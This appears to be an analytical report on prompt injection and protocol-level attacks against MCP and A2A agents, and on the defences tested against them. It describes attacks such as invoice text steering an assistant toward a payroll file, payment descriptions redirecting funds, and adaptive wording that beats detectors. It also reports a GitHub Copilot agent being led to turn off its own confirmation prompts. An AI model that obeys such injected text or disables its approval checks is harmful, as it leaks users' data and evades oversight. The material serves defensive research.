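Grafana, which makes monitoring software, also fixed an SSRF flaw in its MCP server. Researchers at the security company Pillar found that the server accepted any correctly formatted session identifier, even one it had never issued, so an attacker without a login might have been able to exploit the flaw. Grafana added optional token protection but called it an improvement rather than a vulnerability fix, according to SC Media's *Grafana fixes critical SSRF flaw affecting Grafana MCP servers*. Counts of confirmed flaws therefore depend partly on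 how each vendor classifies them.

### Is protocol pivoting a new kind of attack?

Mohiuddin uses "protocol pivoting" for something broader than SSRF. He introduced the term in the preprint *Protocol Pivoting* (2026) for attacks that get in through one protocol and then use its trust relationships to gain powers available only through another. He gives a sequence of steps in an IETF draft from June, Syed (2026), in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (he signs it with a different part of his name). Applied to the furniture maker, it would go as follows:

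1. An instruction in the supplier's invoice enters the assistant's context.
2. The assistant calls an MCP tool that reaches an internal service.
3. The assistant delegates a task to the invoice checker over A2A, and the invoice checker treats it as a normal request from a trusted partner.
4. The invoice checker deals with an outside service in the furniture maker's name.

Markus Vervier of the security company X41 D-Sec objects that this is essentially prompt injection. He is right about how it starts, since the attack works only if the assistant follows text from an outsider. The new name draws attention to the third step, where the invoice checker may accept from the assistant what it would have refused from the supplier. But researchers had already demonstrated that step, under the names prompt infection in 2024 and control-flow hijacking in 2025, so little about the attack seems new.

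SSRF is a flaw in the server, separate from prompt injection. A server that fetches any address is unsafe even when a person calls it directly. Its developer can fix this, but the fix wouldn't make any model harder to mislead. The supplier's instruction would still reach the assistant, which could still open the payroll file.

The October disclosures are good evidence that deployed MCP servers have SSRF flaws, but there is no comparable evidence that anyone has completed all four steps in a deployed system. The Russian report describes Mohiuddin as having demonstrated attacks that pass from agent to agent on systems linked to these organisations. The vendors describe narrower flaws. Google's description mentions a malicious prompt as one possible cause, but no second agent or second protocol. In June, Syed tested his scanner only on servers built to contain the flaws, and described testing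 on production systems as future work.

The draft is an individual submission, not a standard. It claims that MCP has no binding security requirements, although MCP requires servers to check that a token was meant for them. It also tells servers to refuse tool calls until the opening handshake is complete, but MCP's July 2026 revision removed that handshake.

### OX Security's dispute with Anthropic

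An MCP host launches a local server, such as the file reader, by running a command from its configuration. It then exchanges text with the new program through STDIO (standard input and output). In April 2026, the security company OX Security reported that MCP's official software kits run whatever command they receive. If the command doesn't start an MCP server, the kit returns an error, but only after the command has run.

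The researchers first noticed this behaviour in GPT Researcher, an open-source agent that let users add a server by typing in a command. Anyone with access to that form could take over the machine running GPT Researcher. The researchers traced the behaviour to the official MCP code and reported using it to run commands on six live services of companies with paying customers, according to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*. This is stronger evidence than a test on the researchers' own machines, though it is self-reported.

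OX Security described four ways to exploit the launch mechanism, which the Russian magazine Хакер's *В MCP нашли критическую уязвимость, но в Anthropic называю ее «ожидаемым поведением»* (2026) summarises:

- *Direct commands.* The attacker enters a command where a product asks for a server's settings.
- *Bypassing a list of allowed programs.* The attacker hides the command in the arguments of a program on the list.
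- *Prompt injection.* A prompt leads a coding assistant to change its own MCP configuration. Only Windsurf's version of this flaw received an official identifier, because the other vendors considered the problem already known.
- *Marketplaces.* Developers install a malicious server from a public catalogue. Nine of the eleven catalogues that the researchers tried accepted a harmless test entry.

Anthropic replied that this wasn't a valid vulnerability because it "requires explicit user permission for the file change". Anthropic and LangChain, whose adapter GPT Researcher used, said the behaviour was expected. Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with STDIO adapters and to make developers responsible for securing their code. OX Security answered that tens of thousands of developers can't each be expected to find and fix a danger in an official kit, and that one change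 to the protocol would protect them all.

Each side is right about a different situation. Anthropic's wording fits a person whose coding assistant asks before it edits a configuration file on her own computer. She chooses which program to run, and a launcher that couldn't run programs would be useless. The wording doesn't fit a web service like the one OX Security started with, because a stranger supplies the command, the service's owner suffers the damage, and nobody asks the owner for permission. But the service's developer also made a mistake by letting strangers control the launcher. OX Security's proposed change would have to stop such mistakes while still letting honest users run local servers of their choice.

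This is mainly a problem of command execution and of who should prevent it. Only the third attack is semantic, so a model that resisted every injected instruction would not prevent the other three. The first two don't require a model to read or misunderstand anything, and the marketplace attack can work as soon as someone installs and starts the server.

The scale is also less certain than the headlines suggested. OX Security reported more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers, packages with over 150 million downloads and as many as 200,000 servers at risk. Download counts don't measure installations, and a server that uses the kit is at risk only if an attacker can influence the launch command. The ten numbered flaws in specific products are firmer evidence. When Хакер reported on them on 24 April, only three had patches.

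### Payments and agentic commerce

Agentic commerce platforms let agents find and pay for services on a user's behalf. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (Louck, 27 July 2026) examines three: Coralos, a server that coordinates agents; Fetch.ai's uAgents, a framework with a central registry; and Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). The paper lists 33 vulnerabilities and argues that most research has focused too much on how models can be misled.

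Louck's central distinction is between structural and semantic attacks. An attack is structural if, for every model the platform might use, the attacker has some way to carry it out that succeeds with probability 1. It is semantic if its chance of success depends on the model. The 33 vulnerabilities consist of one chain that combines three others, plus 32 that fall into five structural classes:

| Structural weakness | Vulnerabilities |
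|---|---|
| The platform checks who is calling but not what the caller may do | 13 |
| A payment's state can change between a check and the action | 9 |
| Login secrets pass through a place that others can read, such as a log | 4 |
| The platform accepts registry entries without an integrity check | 3 |
| The payment address comes from an untrusted source | 3 |

One of the Coralos flaws was that it put each agent's login secret in the web address the agent called and logged those addresses by default. Encrypting the connection can't prevent this leak, because the server decrypts the address before logging it. In a live test, Louck obtained a secret from the logs 138 milliseconds after a session began and used it to connect with the same access as the agent.

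Louck reports a 100% success rate wherever he measured structural attacks live, but only 11 of the 33 findings appear to have been run live, nine of them on Coralos. The others rest on code analysis, which can be sound but doesn't show how a configured deployment behaves. For attacks that exploit a race between two requests, the 100% rate also depends on the attacker controlling the timing of those requests. Without that control, on two server processes, the same money was spent twice in 30% of trials when the gap between check and action was 0.1 milliseconds and in 57% when it was 2 milliseconds, but this never happened with a single process.

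In the study's opening example, an attacker advertises a payment service whose description tells agents to send the money to the attacker's account. The description reached the agent every time, but whether the agent followed the instruction depended on the model. Compliance ranged from 0% for three models, including Claude 3 Haiku, to 99–100% for three cheap ones such as GPT-4o mini. The theft is therefore semantic by Louck's own definition, although it sounds structural, and a platform could still block it by restricting payments to approved accounts.

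Louck also built a benchmark, AIP-BENCH, which uses fixed evidence, such as a server's status code or the account number in a payment, to determine whether an attack succeeded. Some prompt-injection benchmarks instead use a language model to judge success, which can introduce that model's errors. His defence, PCAT, is a program that inspects traffic in front of a platform. In his tests, it stopped all the attacks it could observe in four of the structural classes, but it only warned about exposed login secrets.

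Louck demonstrated these attacks on real software, but in installations he ran himself, with accounts on a cryptocurrency test network. He does not report that any customer lost money. Ten of the eleven Coralos findings still applied to the next version he checked.

### Attacks with real victims

The German web host Mittwald ran an MCP server that let customers manage their hosting through an AI assistant. An attacker used a flaw in that server to obtain the session tokens of people who had connected to it and broke into 56 customer projects, according to *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026), which draws on the company's incident report. A session token proves that its holder has already logged in, so the attacker didn't need passwords. Mittwald believes the attacker used AI tools, but the only evidence it has offered is the timing of log entries.

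This is the strongest kind of evidence, but it concerns a conventional attack. The attacker stole credentials from a faulty server, and the published account doesn't mention any assistant following a planted instruction. The case shows that connecting agents to a service can give attackers a new way into it, even if the agents behave perfectly.

A malicious server has also reached real users. In September 2025, Koi Security reported that postmark-mcp, an unofficial package for sending email through the Postmark service, had started sending a hidden copy of every message to its developer. Earlier versions had been harmless, so this was a rug pull. Here too, the tool's code caused the harm and would have done so whichever model called the tool.

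Malicious entries in public catalogues are more common than documented victims. Louck cites earlier surveys that confirmed 157 malicious entries in registries of agent tools and skills and found tool-poisoning behaviour in 5.5% of MCP servers. But an entry does no damage until someone installs it. Scanners that look for suspicious descriptions can also mistake a legitimate instruction for an attack.

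There are very few publicly documented cases in which an outside attacker harmed identifiable victims by using text to mislead an agent over MCP or A2A. This may be because such attacks are still rare. Criminals can steal tokens and publish malicious packages without guessing how a particular model will react to their wording, and laboratory success rates for misleading text vary widely between models.

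But semantic attacks are also harder to notice. If the supplier's invoice led the assistant to send out the payroll file, the logs would show two permitted calls from an authenticated client, and the manager would still get a sensible answer about her invoice. Someone who later found the payroll data online might blame a stolen password or a careless employee, and would learn otherwise only by recovering the exact text the model had read. None of the protocols requires anyone to keep that text, and if it came from a web page, the attacker may have changed the page since.

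When agents from several companies are involved, each company may also have only part of the evidence. A company that works out what happened may still have no duty to publish it, particularly if the stolen data was its own. Mittwald's attacker, by contrast, exploited a faulty server belonging to one company, which had the logs and had to explain to its customers that 56 projects were affected.

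## Which defences hold once the model has read an attacker's text?

Once the supplier's invoice is in the assistant's context, the furniture maker can try to detect the hostile text, or it can assume that detection will sometimes fail and limit what the assistant can do next. Detection defences often look strong against a fixed set of attacks, but most fail when the attacker can revise the wording. Limits on the assistant's actions work much better, although strict ones also stop it from finishing many legitimate tasks.

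### Recognising hostile text

A detector, usually a small classifier, checks each tool result before the agent reads it and removes or flags anything that looks like an injection. Other defences leave the injected text in place and try to make the agent's model ignore it. Spotlighting marks which text came from outside, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. Developers can also train the model on examples of attacks.

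Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve defences against attackers who adapted to each one. Two of the twelve mainly deal with jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. The researchers used several automated methods and ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

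Several of these tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent uses simulated tools for tasks such as banking and office work. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, but an automated search for better wording raised the rate above 95% for both. For Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. Adapted attacks also succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the four detectors, and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. Many of the successful texts weren't obviously harmful, so a detector could have caught them only by also flagging more legitimate text.

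These attackers had plenty of computing power and could see a detector's confidence score after each attempt, advantages the timber supplier probably wouldn't have. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, not how much work it would take.

A much weaker attacker, who learns only how many user tasks an injection succeeded in, still does fairly well. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having a language model write an injection and revise it over six rounds using only that count. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the success rate against PIGuard rose from 0.0% for the fixed attack to 28.0% for the adapted one. The rate rose from 12.6% to 33.4% against DataFilter, which uses a language model to clean the text, and from 7.2% to 15.4% against the ProtectAI detector. The defences did help, since adapted attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time without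 one.

A low attack success rate may reflect the model more than the defence. The fixed attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so almost any defence tested on that model would have looked effective.

How well a defence holds also depends on the user's request. Ma and colleagues sorted tasks by how much the user left to outside text. With PIGuard installed, adapted attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 17.3% of the time when the request specified the action and all its details, and 54.2% when it left the action itself open. If the manager asks her assistant to do whatever the supplier's letter requires, an attacker can write the harmful step as an ordinary item in the letter, and a detector that looks for commands aimed at an AI has nothing to find.

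Detectors also remove text that the agent needs. In the AutoDojo tests, PIGuard and ProtectAI reduced the share of tasks completed when there was no attack by between a quarter and a half on every model. This loss can be larger than the detector's false-alarm rate, because one false alarm can ruin a task that involves many documents. For instance, if a detector wrongly flagged 1% of tool results and each task needed 20 results, about 18% of attack-free tasks would have at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18).

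All these agent tests put the attack in the data that a tool returns. They provide little evidence about scanners that look for poisoned tool descriptions, because MCPTox found that an attack worded for one channel can fail almost completely in the other.

### What pinning a definition catches

Pinning checks whether a tool's definition has changed, not whether it is hostile. When the manager approves the web reader, her client computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of each tool's name, description and schema, and does so again whenever the server lists its tools. If even one character has changed, the hashes differ, and the client can refuse to use the tool until someone reviews it.

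Comparing a tool's current description with the approved one reliably catches rug pulls in which the vendor rewrites the description after approval. The check takes little compute and doesn't depend on any model's judgement, yet none of the frameworks that Shaikh and Montaruli studied performed it.

A pin doesn't help if the description was already poisoned when the manager approved it, and it doesn't cover what the tool returns. It also misses changes to the tool's code, which Kan and colleagues' attack relied on. The furniture maker could also pin the file reader's installed package, since that runs on the manager's computer, but it can't pin the web reader's code, which runs on the vendor's machines.

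Honest vendors also change their tool descriptions, and each change requires another review. If reviewers start approving changes without reading them, the pin will still detect a malicious change, but nobody will block it.

### Planning before the assistant reads anything

CaMeL, a defence that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps outside text away from the model that chooses the actions. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, describe it as a refinement of Simon Willison's "dual-LLM pattern", which uses two models. The planner sees the user's request but never reads untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but can't call tools. An invoice check would go roughly like this:

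1. The planner reads the manager's request and writes a short program. The program opens the latest invoice, gets the price from it, fetches the supplier's price page, gets the listed price, sends both to the invoice checker and reports the answer.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. When it needs the price, it gives the invoice to the quarantined model, which returns the number 62.
3. The invoice also contains the supplier's notice that nobody can validate it without the payroll file. The quarantined model may believe this, but the program has no step that opens the payroll file, and the quarantined model can't add one.

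The supplier can still choose the values that the program uses. A false price passes unchecked, and so would a false bank account number if the program made payments.

A fixed plan also works poorly with a remote agent that asks questions. In the benign version of the task, the invoice checker paused to request the purchase order, which the planner would have had to anticipate. The planner could instead write a program that supplies whatever the invoice checker requests, but then outside text would again determine the action. Garby and colleagues saw a similar problem when they ran CaMeL with its policy checks off. The user asked the agent to follow a file's instructions, the planner wrote a program that ran whichever tool calls the file named, and the attack succeeded in two runs.

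### Labels that stop the payroll file but not the purchase order

Information-flow control deals with the values that a plan leaves open. Each piece of data carries a confidentiality label, which records who may receive it, and an integrity label, which records whether it came from a trusted source. When software combines two pieces, the result takes the stricter label of each kind.

A simple rule for outgoing messages follows the two checks that Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *KAIROS*, use. Let C(m) be the highest confidentiality level of any data in message m, and K(d) the level that destination d has clearance for. The host sends the message only if:

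C(m) ≤ K(d), and the choice of d came from a trusted source

Suppose the furniture maker sorts its data into three levels, from least to most sensitive: public (price pages), business (invoices and purchase orders) and restricted (the payroll file). The web reader has clearance for public data, the invoice checker for business data and the manager for everything. The company has put the invoice checker on a list of approved agents, so the choice of that agent counts as trusted.

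| Outgoing message | Highest level in it | Recipient's clearance | Source of the destination | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address of the price page, to the web reader | Public | Public | Company records | Send |
| Invoice and prices, to the invoice checker | Business | Business | Approved list | Send |
| Purchase order, to the invoice checker | Business | Business | Approved list | Send |
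| Payroll file, to the invoice checker | Restricted | Business | Approved list | Block |
| Payroll data inside a web address, to the web reader | Restricted | Public | Supplier's invoice | Block |
| Final report, to the manager | Business | Restricted | Manager's request | Send |

Both checks allow the honest request, including the purchase order that the invoice checker asked for partway through. The payroll file stays inside the company however the supplier words the invoice, because neither check depends on the wording. The same rule would block the cross-server leak that Snyk demonstrated, provided one host labelled the data from both servers.

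Labels become much less precise when one model reads everything. If the assistant's model has both the payroll file and the invoice in its context, software can't determine which one influenced a given sentence. To be safe, the host has to label all the model's output as restricted. An injection that only got the payroll file opened would therefore block even the legitimate message to the invoice checker. CaMeL partly avoids this because its program keeps the two documents as separate values with separate labels.

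The rule also depends on correct labels. If a colleague saved a payroll summary in the invoices folder, and the folder determined the label, the summary could leave the company. And the rule doesn't protect against the false price of €62, which the manager is allowed to see.

Some useful tasks break a strict integrity rule. If the company let the assistant pay invoices, the payment tool would require a trusted amount, but the amount comes from the supplier. Someone has to decide that the software may trust this value, which is called endorsement. A developer can limit the danger by endorsing only a choice from a fixed list. If the quarantined model may answer only "pay", "query" or "reject", the supplier can influence which answer it gives, which carries at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits, but can't insert a sentence or an account number.

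### What noninterference guarantees

Noninterference is the standard way to state that labels really do their job. Take two runs of a system that differ only in data that a certain observer may not see. Whatever the observer does see must be the same in both. If a ≈ b means that a and b look identical to the observer, and P is the system, then:

if a ≈ b, then P(a) ≈ P(b)

For the furniture maker, this means that replacing the payroll file would not change the messages the invoice checker receives. The same formula covers integrity if a and b differ only in untrusted text. In that case, rewriting the supplier's invoice must not change any output labelled as trusted.

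Language models complicate the definition because they choose words partly at random, so two runs can differ even with identical inputs. The comparison has to be between probabilities. Programs may also fail to finish, and most information-flow systems tolerate a secret's influence on whether that happens. Garby and colleagues combine the two by requiring that the results for both inputs fit under a single set of probabilities that adds up to at most 1. If p(o) and q(o) are the chances of each visible outcome o for the two inputs, the condition is:

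sum over all o of max(p(o), q(o)) ≤ 1

Suppose the assistant marks its message to the invoice checker "urgent" or "routine". With one payroll file, it writes "urgent" 60% of the time and "routine" 30%, and fails to finish in the other 10%. With another file, the figures are 55%, 35% and 10%. The larger chance is 60% for "urgent" and 35% for "routine". These add up to 95%, so the condition holds, and the unfinished runs could account for the difference between the files. If the chances were 90% and 10% with one file and 10% and 90% with the other, the sum would be 180%, and the mark would reveal something about the payroll. For programs that always finish, the condition requires each mark to have the same probability with both files.

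### The LLMbda calculus

Garby and colleagues prove this property for LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. Every value has a label, and a program can start a separate conversation with a model or clear an old one, so a developer can build CaMeL's separation inside the language. The theorem covers every LLMbda program, including those a model writes while the agent is running, and it doesn't assume that the model behaves well. The Lean proof checker has verified the theorem. The proofs also cover the interpreter that runs the agent, so they apply to the code people use as well as to the design.

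A program that endorses untrusted data gives up some integrity protection, but a second theorem shows that attackers can't exploit this to leak secrets.

The researchers read CaMeL's code and found two ways a secret could leak, which show why such proofs are useful. CaMeL raises a variable's confidentiality label only if the program changes that variable. If a secret determines whether the change happens, an unchanged variable keeps its public label even though its value reveals the secret. CaMeL also retries failed programs from outside the part of the system that tracks labels. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts could reveal the whole secret one bit at a time.

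They also tested an agent written in LLMbda on AgentDojo's banking tasks. They ran each of the 144 combinations of 16 user tasks and nine attacks three times on each of three models. The agent resisted the attack in all but two of the 1,296 runs. The next table compares it with CaMeL on the two models tested with both. CaMeL's totals are smaller because the researchers left out its runs that didn't complete.

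| System | Honest tasks completed, GPT-5.2 | Honest tasks completed, MiMo-v2.5 | Attacks that succeeded, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMbda agent | 36 of 48 | 31 of 48 | 2 of 864 |
| CaMeL, policy checks off | 32 of 48 | 34 of 48 | 5 of 622 |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | 18 of 48 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 588 |

Policy checks reduced the number of tasks CaMeL completed by nearly half, and in this test few attacks were left for them to stop. In 97 of the 144 combinations, the attack needed a tool that the planner's program would never call, so separating the planning was generally enough to stop it. Only the other 47 combinations, or 423 of the LLMbda agent's 1,296 runs, tested the labels.

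The LLMbda agent seems to stay useful without losing security, but the comparison is somewhat biased in its favour because it enforces only a subset of CaMeL's policies and its planner is allowed to endorse data when it writes the program. Without that permission, MiMo-v2.5 completed 26 tasks instead of 31. The uncertainty is also large, since the 48 runs cover only 16 different tasks, and the attacks came from a fixed set. Rewording the attacks should affect this agent less than a detector, since the labels don't depend on wording.

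In both successful attacks, the user asked the agent to follow a text file's instructions for paying a bill, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The planner had endorsed those contents in advance because the agent could not complete the task otherwise.

### Authorizing each call, or delaying the decision

A company can also check every tool call against a policy just before the call runs, without separating the agent's models. Progent does this with rules about which tools the agent may call and with which arguments. A language model derives the rules from the user's request and can update them during the task. For the invoice check, a rule might let the assistant send the invoice checker only documents from the invoices and orders folders.

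Rules are hard to write before anyone knows what the task will need. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, Progent limited attack success to 1.7%, but agents using it completed only 6.7% of legitimate tasks.

Kairos, which Hempel and colleagues built mainly for coding agents, is designed to avoid deciding too early whether to allow an action. It runs the whole agent in a small virtual machine and controls everything that leaves it, so tool calls and scripts the agent wrote itself go through the same checks. Kairos can release, refuse or defer each file change or network request.

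Deferral helps when a legitimate action and the first step of an attack look the same. For example, a coding agent might follow an outside guide that tells it to install a script that runs whenever someone saves a new version of the project. Many legitimate guides include such a step. Kairos defers the decision by applying the change to a temporary copy and letting the agent continue. If the script then tries to send out a private key, the policy blocks the request. The blocked request is good evidence that the script is hostile, so the separate language model that decides all deferred actions can discard the script before it reaches the real project.

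The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, then the percentage of legitimate tasks completed when there was no attack. Hempel and colleagues ran the AgentDojo tests themselves, with GPT-4.1 as the agent. For the other two benchmarks, they ran only Kairos and took the remaining figures from the benchmarks' own papers.

| Defence | AgentDojo | AgentDyn (open-ended tasks) | AutoDojo (adapted attacks) |
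|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0 / 82.7 | 37.8 / 53.3 | 52.4 / 66.7 |
| Spotlighting | 49.2 / 81.7 | 27.6 / 55.0 | 46.8 / 59.6 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 44.6 / 87.6 | 31.2 / 63.3 | 36.3 / 59.6 |
| Injection detector | 9.5 / 40.1 | 0.9 / 0.0 | 15.4 / 47.4 |
| Progent | 11.5 / 78.2 | 1.7 / 6.7 | 7.7 / 63.2 |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | 0.2 / 38.0 | Not tested | Not included |
| Kairos | 2.7 / 85.1 | 1.7 / 51.7 | 8.8 / 65.3 |

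On AgentDojo, CaMeL stopped almost every attack but completed fewer than half as many legitimate tasks as the undefended agent, which is consistent with Garby and colleagues' result. Kairos caused no drop in legitimate tasks completed on the same benchmark. When the researchers made it refuse everything it would normally defer, attack success barely changed, but the completion rate for legitimate tasks fell from 85.1% to 42.7%. Kairos therefore gets most of its security from its policy and recovers most of its usefulness through the deferred decisions.

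Under attack, Kairos completed fewer open-ended tasks than the undefended agent (37.1% versus 55.5%) because later steps often depended on an action that Kairos was still holding.

Kairos guarantees less than these figures might suggest. Nothing leaves the virtual machine without a decision, even if the agent is completely hostile, but the decision may be wrong. Kairos recognises sensitive data by comparing the text of outgoing messages with what the agent has read. If the assistant encoded the payroll file before sending it to the invoice checker, Kairos might find no match and release it. The researchers' threat model excludes such disguises. The language model that decides deferred actions also reads the attacker's text as evidence, so the attacker can try to persuade it.

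The tests didn't use the virtual machine either, because the benchmarks simulate their tools inside one program. The researchers connected Kairos to the simulated tool calls instead. They ran each configuration once.

Deferring a decision would probably help less with delegation than with files. Kairos can undo a change to a temporary copy, but a message to the invoice checker can't be undone once sent. The assistant also usually needs the answer before it can continue, so the host would have to decide at once, with the same evidence as any other policy check.

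### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys

Noninterference is too strict for many useful agents, because they have to act on untrusted text, for example to pay the amount on an invoice. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) instead compares the real agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan and reads the same kinds of documents, but never obeys instructions in them. The real agent has relative integrity if anything an attacker can make it do is something the reference agent could also do, given the same trusted inputs and some choice of untrusted text.

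More exactly, the test applies to runs that had the same trusted inputs but different sequences of inputs and actions, so something other than the trusted inputs must have caused the difference. The reference agent must be able to produce each of those sequences.

Dongol's example is an agent that pays one invoice from an email. If the invoice contains an instruction to change the payee to someone else, the test accepts the result, because an invoice that named that person as payee would have the same effect on the reference agent. If the instruction is to make a second payment or delete the email, the test rejects the result, because the reference agent never does either. By the same reasoning, the false price of €62 would pass and accessing the payroll file would fail. The test therefore distinguishes gains that depend on the agent obeying the attacker's instructions from gains that anyone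 could make by putting false information on an invoice.

Dongol pairs this with relative security, which asks the same question about leaks, and with relative robustness, which requires the reference agent to match a leak and its accompanying actions in the same runs. He then judges small formal models of common defences, with proofs that a computer has checked:

| Defence | No new leaks | No new actions | Both in the same runs |
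|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw risky tools at the first untrusted read | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Withdraw them later | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Allow only listed arguments | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Spotlighting | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Planner and quarantined model, no labels | Fails | Holds | Fails |
| Planner and quarantined model, with labels | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| User approves the tool | Fails | Fails | Fails |
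| User approves the exact call | Holds | Holds | Holds |

The defence in the fifth row doesn't prevent leaks, because an injection can make the quarantined model quote the user's private notes in an answer that the plan was going to send anyway. The defence in the third row doesn't prevent unwanted actions, because an injection can still trigger a call that is permitted but isn't part of the plan. In the last row, Dongol assumes that the model eventually stops obeying injections.

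These verdicts apply to simplified agents and assume a worst-case model. Spotlighting, for example, counts as failing because some model might ignore the markings. The table doesn't show how often a real product would fail. A defence that holds can also stop an agent from doing useful work. If the furniture maker withdrew the assistant's ability to send messages as soon as it read an invoice, the assistant couldn't use the invoice checker.

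The third column catches a fairly subtle mistake, which is letting a model perform a security check. In one of Dongol's models, a support desk asks a quarantined model whether an email contains the customer's credential. The design passes the first two tests because an honest customer could get the same reply, and anyone who guesses a credential already learns whether the guess is right. But an attacker may find one phrase that the model accepts for every customer. Instead, the model should extract the credential and ordinary code should compare it with the customer's. Similarly, the furniture maker shouldn't ask a model whether the bank account on an invoice matches the supplier's records.

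None of these defences helps when the user has told the agent to do what a document says. Both of the LLMbda agent's failures came from tasks of this kind, as did the adapted attacks that still worked against Kairos. The LLMbda case would probably satisfy relative integrity, because a reference agent following the same plan would also pay whoever the file named. The company would still lose the money, so it needs a separate check that the document is genuine.

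### Asking a person

Approval works only if the person approves the exact action. If the manager allows her assistant to "use the file reader" or "send messages to the invoice checker", an injection can use that permission to read or send the payroll file. She has to see which file goes to whom, and the software has to do exactly what she approved.

The agent must not be able to change its approval setting. Dongol models a flaw in GitHub Copilot's agent mode, in which text in a source file got the agent to turn off its confirmation prompts and then run a command. The agent needed approval to run commands, but not to edit the settings file that controlled this requirement.

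How well people do at this is still mostly a guess. Hempel and colleagues say that a person could decide Kairos's deferred actions, but they tested every defence without one. On AgentDojo tasks without an attack, using GPT-4.1, the policy released 83% of actions, so a person would have had to decide the other 17%, or three or four in a task with 20 actions. The language model that decided these actions in their tests refused only one across all the runs without an attack. An attacker's request would look like the others, and a person who finds almost every request harmless may well stop reading them.

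Approval seems most useful for rare, serious actions, such as a payment to a new account. Labels can help pick these out and can show the manager what she most needs to know, for example that the account number came from the supplier's email and not from the company's records.

### Defences across several agents and companies

None of the results above come from testing agents from different companies together. AgentDojo, AgentDyn and AutoDojo each test one agent with simulated tools, and CaMeL's two models belong to one system under one operator. The formal work is similarly limited, since LLMbda's theorem assumes that all data sources are inside the program and Dongol's agents act alone. An adapted attack that had to pass through a second company's agent could be harder or easier to stop, and these experiments don't show which.

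The wider literature has the same gap. Chu sorted the papers in the survey into a grid of 28 cells, by the part of the system they concern and how long an attack takes to work. Seven cells had no published defence, and three of those contained documented attacks. One of the seven covers attacks that build up over several sessions through the wider ecosystem of tools and agents. Chu did the sorting alone, so another reader might have placed some papers differently.

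The furniture maker can still use some of these defences without anyone else's cooperation. Its host can treat every message from the invoice checker as untrusted, even after the checker has authenticated, and give the checker a fixed clearance. A request for the payroll file would then fail the confidentiality check even if the supplier had completely deceived the checker. But because the checker's reports are untrusted, none could lead to a payment until someone endorsed it.

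The furniture maker's labels apply only within its own systems. When the invoice reaches the invoice checker, A2A doesn't convey that the text came from the supplier or that only certain parties may see it. The invoice checker's operator would have to label the data again, and the furniture maker can't check whether it does because it can't see how that agent runs.

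## Which changes to the protocols would narrow the gap?

The furniture maker can label its own data, but it can't make the invoice checker respect those labels or reveal which agent is actually requesting a login. That would require rules that both companies follow. Researchers have proposed protocol changes that would give each conversation an owner, record who delegated what, tie credentials to one agent, and let third parties vouch for agents and tools. These changes would block several attacks available to an adversary that follows the protocols, but an honest agent could still act on the supplier's text.

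### An owner for each conversation

Lotfi and colleagues propose that a remote agent's server record which authenticated client created each conversation. If another client sends a message with that conversation's context ID, the server must return an authorization error without using the history. The owner can give other clients access, so the furniture maker could still share a conversation with its outside accountant.

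This rule would stop the supplier from using a context ID it had obtained to read or add to the furniture maker's history. It is the easiest change to adopt, because only the remote agent's operator has to act. A2A already has a similar rule for tasks. According to AGNTCY, a server must check a caller's access to a task before running any query that could reveal whether the task exists.

The protection depends on who counts as the client. If the assistant logs in with the company's credentials for every employee, the invoice checker will treat the whole company as one client. A colleague with the context ID could then enter the manager's conversation through the same assistant, unless the assistant's software keeps employees' conversations separate. Even if the supplier can't enter the conversation, its words can still get into the history, because the assistant may copy them from an invoice.

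### A signed record of who asked

In the attack on the manager's tax login, a dishonest invoice checker passed on a login request from the register agent and kept a copy of the credential. Lotfi and colleagues propose a signed record that travels along the delegation chain and accompanies any login request. They suggest basing it on the 2020 standard OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange. An agent gives a login service the token it received and gets back a new one, which names the user and the agent now acting for her and can also list the earlier agents. Because the login service signs the token, no agent can alter the list unnoticed.

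The manager and the tax service could then see something like this:

| Field | Value in the example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| User | The office manager | For whom? |
| Requesting agent | The register agent | Who will use the credential? |
| Earlier agents | The assistant, then the invoice checker | How did the request get here? |
| Task | Check one timber invoice | For what work? |
| Scope | Look up a tax number | What will the credential allow? |
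| Recipient | The tax service | Where will it be valid? |
| Holder's key | The register agent's public key | Whose requests will the tax service accept? |
| Expiry | In ten minutes | For how long? |

The manager would learn that an agent she has never heard of wants to look up a tax number. If the scope were "read all tax returns", she or the tax service could refuse. The invoice checker could still invent a reason to need a login, but it would have to ask under its own name.

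Every agent in the chain and the tax service must support the record. If the invoice checker dropped the record, the protection would be lost unless the register agent refused the task. The companies also need login services they all accept. Under the token exchange standard, a service must decide access based on the user and the current agent, treating earlier agents as information only. The tax service would therefore need a further rule to refuse any request that had passed through the invoice checker.

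### Credentials that work for one agent at one service

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) already requires tokens to name their recipient, which stops a rogue server from using a token elsewhere. But a thief can still use a stolen token at the service it was meant for. The MCP specification warns that such requests look legitimate to that service, and recommends short-lived tokens to limit the damage.

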